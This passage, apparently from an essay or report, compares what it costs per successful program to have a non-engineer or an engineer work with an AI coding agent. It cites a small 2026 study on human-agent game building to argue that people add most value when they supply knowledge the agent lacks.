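The non-engineer may still be the better choice for some jobs. Suppose each session takes an hour, and her time costs $60 an hour while an engineer's costs $150. At success rates of 29% for her and 34% for the engineer, each success costs about $207 of her time or $441 of the engineer's. She loses that advantage if fixing faults in her work costs more than $234 per successful program.

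A person adds most to what an agent can do alone when they have information the agent lacks. In *VibeJam* (2026), 13 students working with an agent built games that were more enjoyable, more creative and better styled than those the agent built by itself. This was a small test with an older model, and it measured taste more than correctness. The administrator can add more than taste because she can supply facts the model lacks, such as which two wards share a pharmacist. An employee who knows neither the wards nor programming would probably add little.
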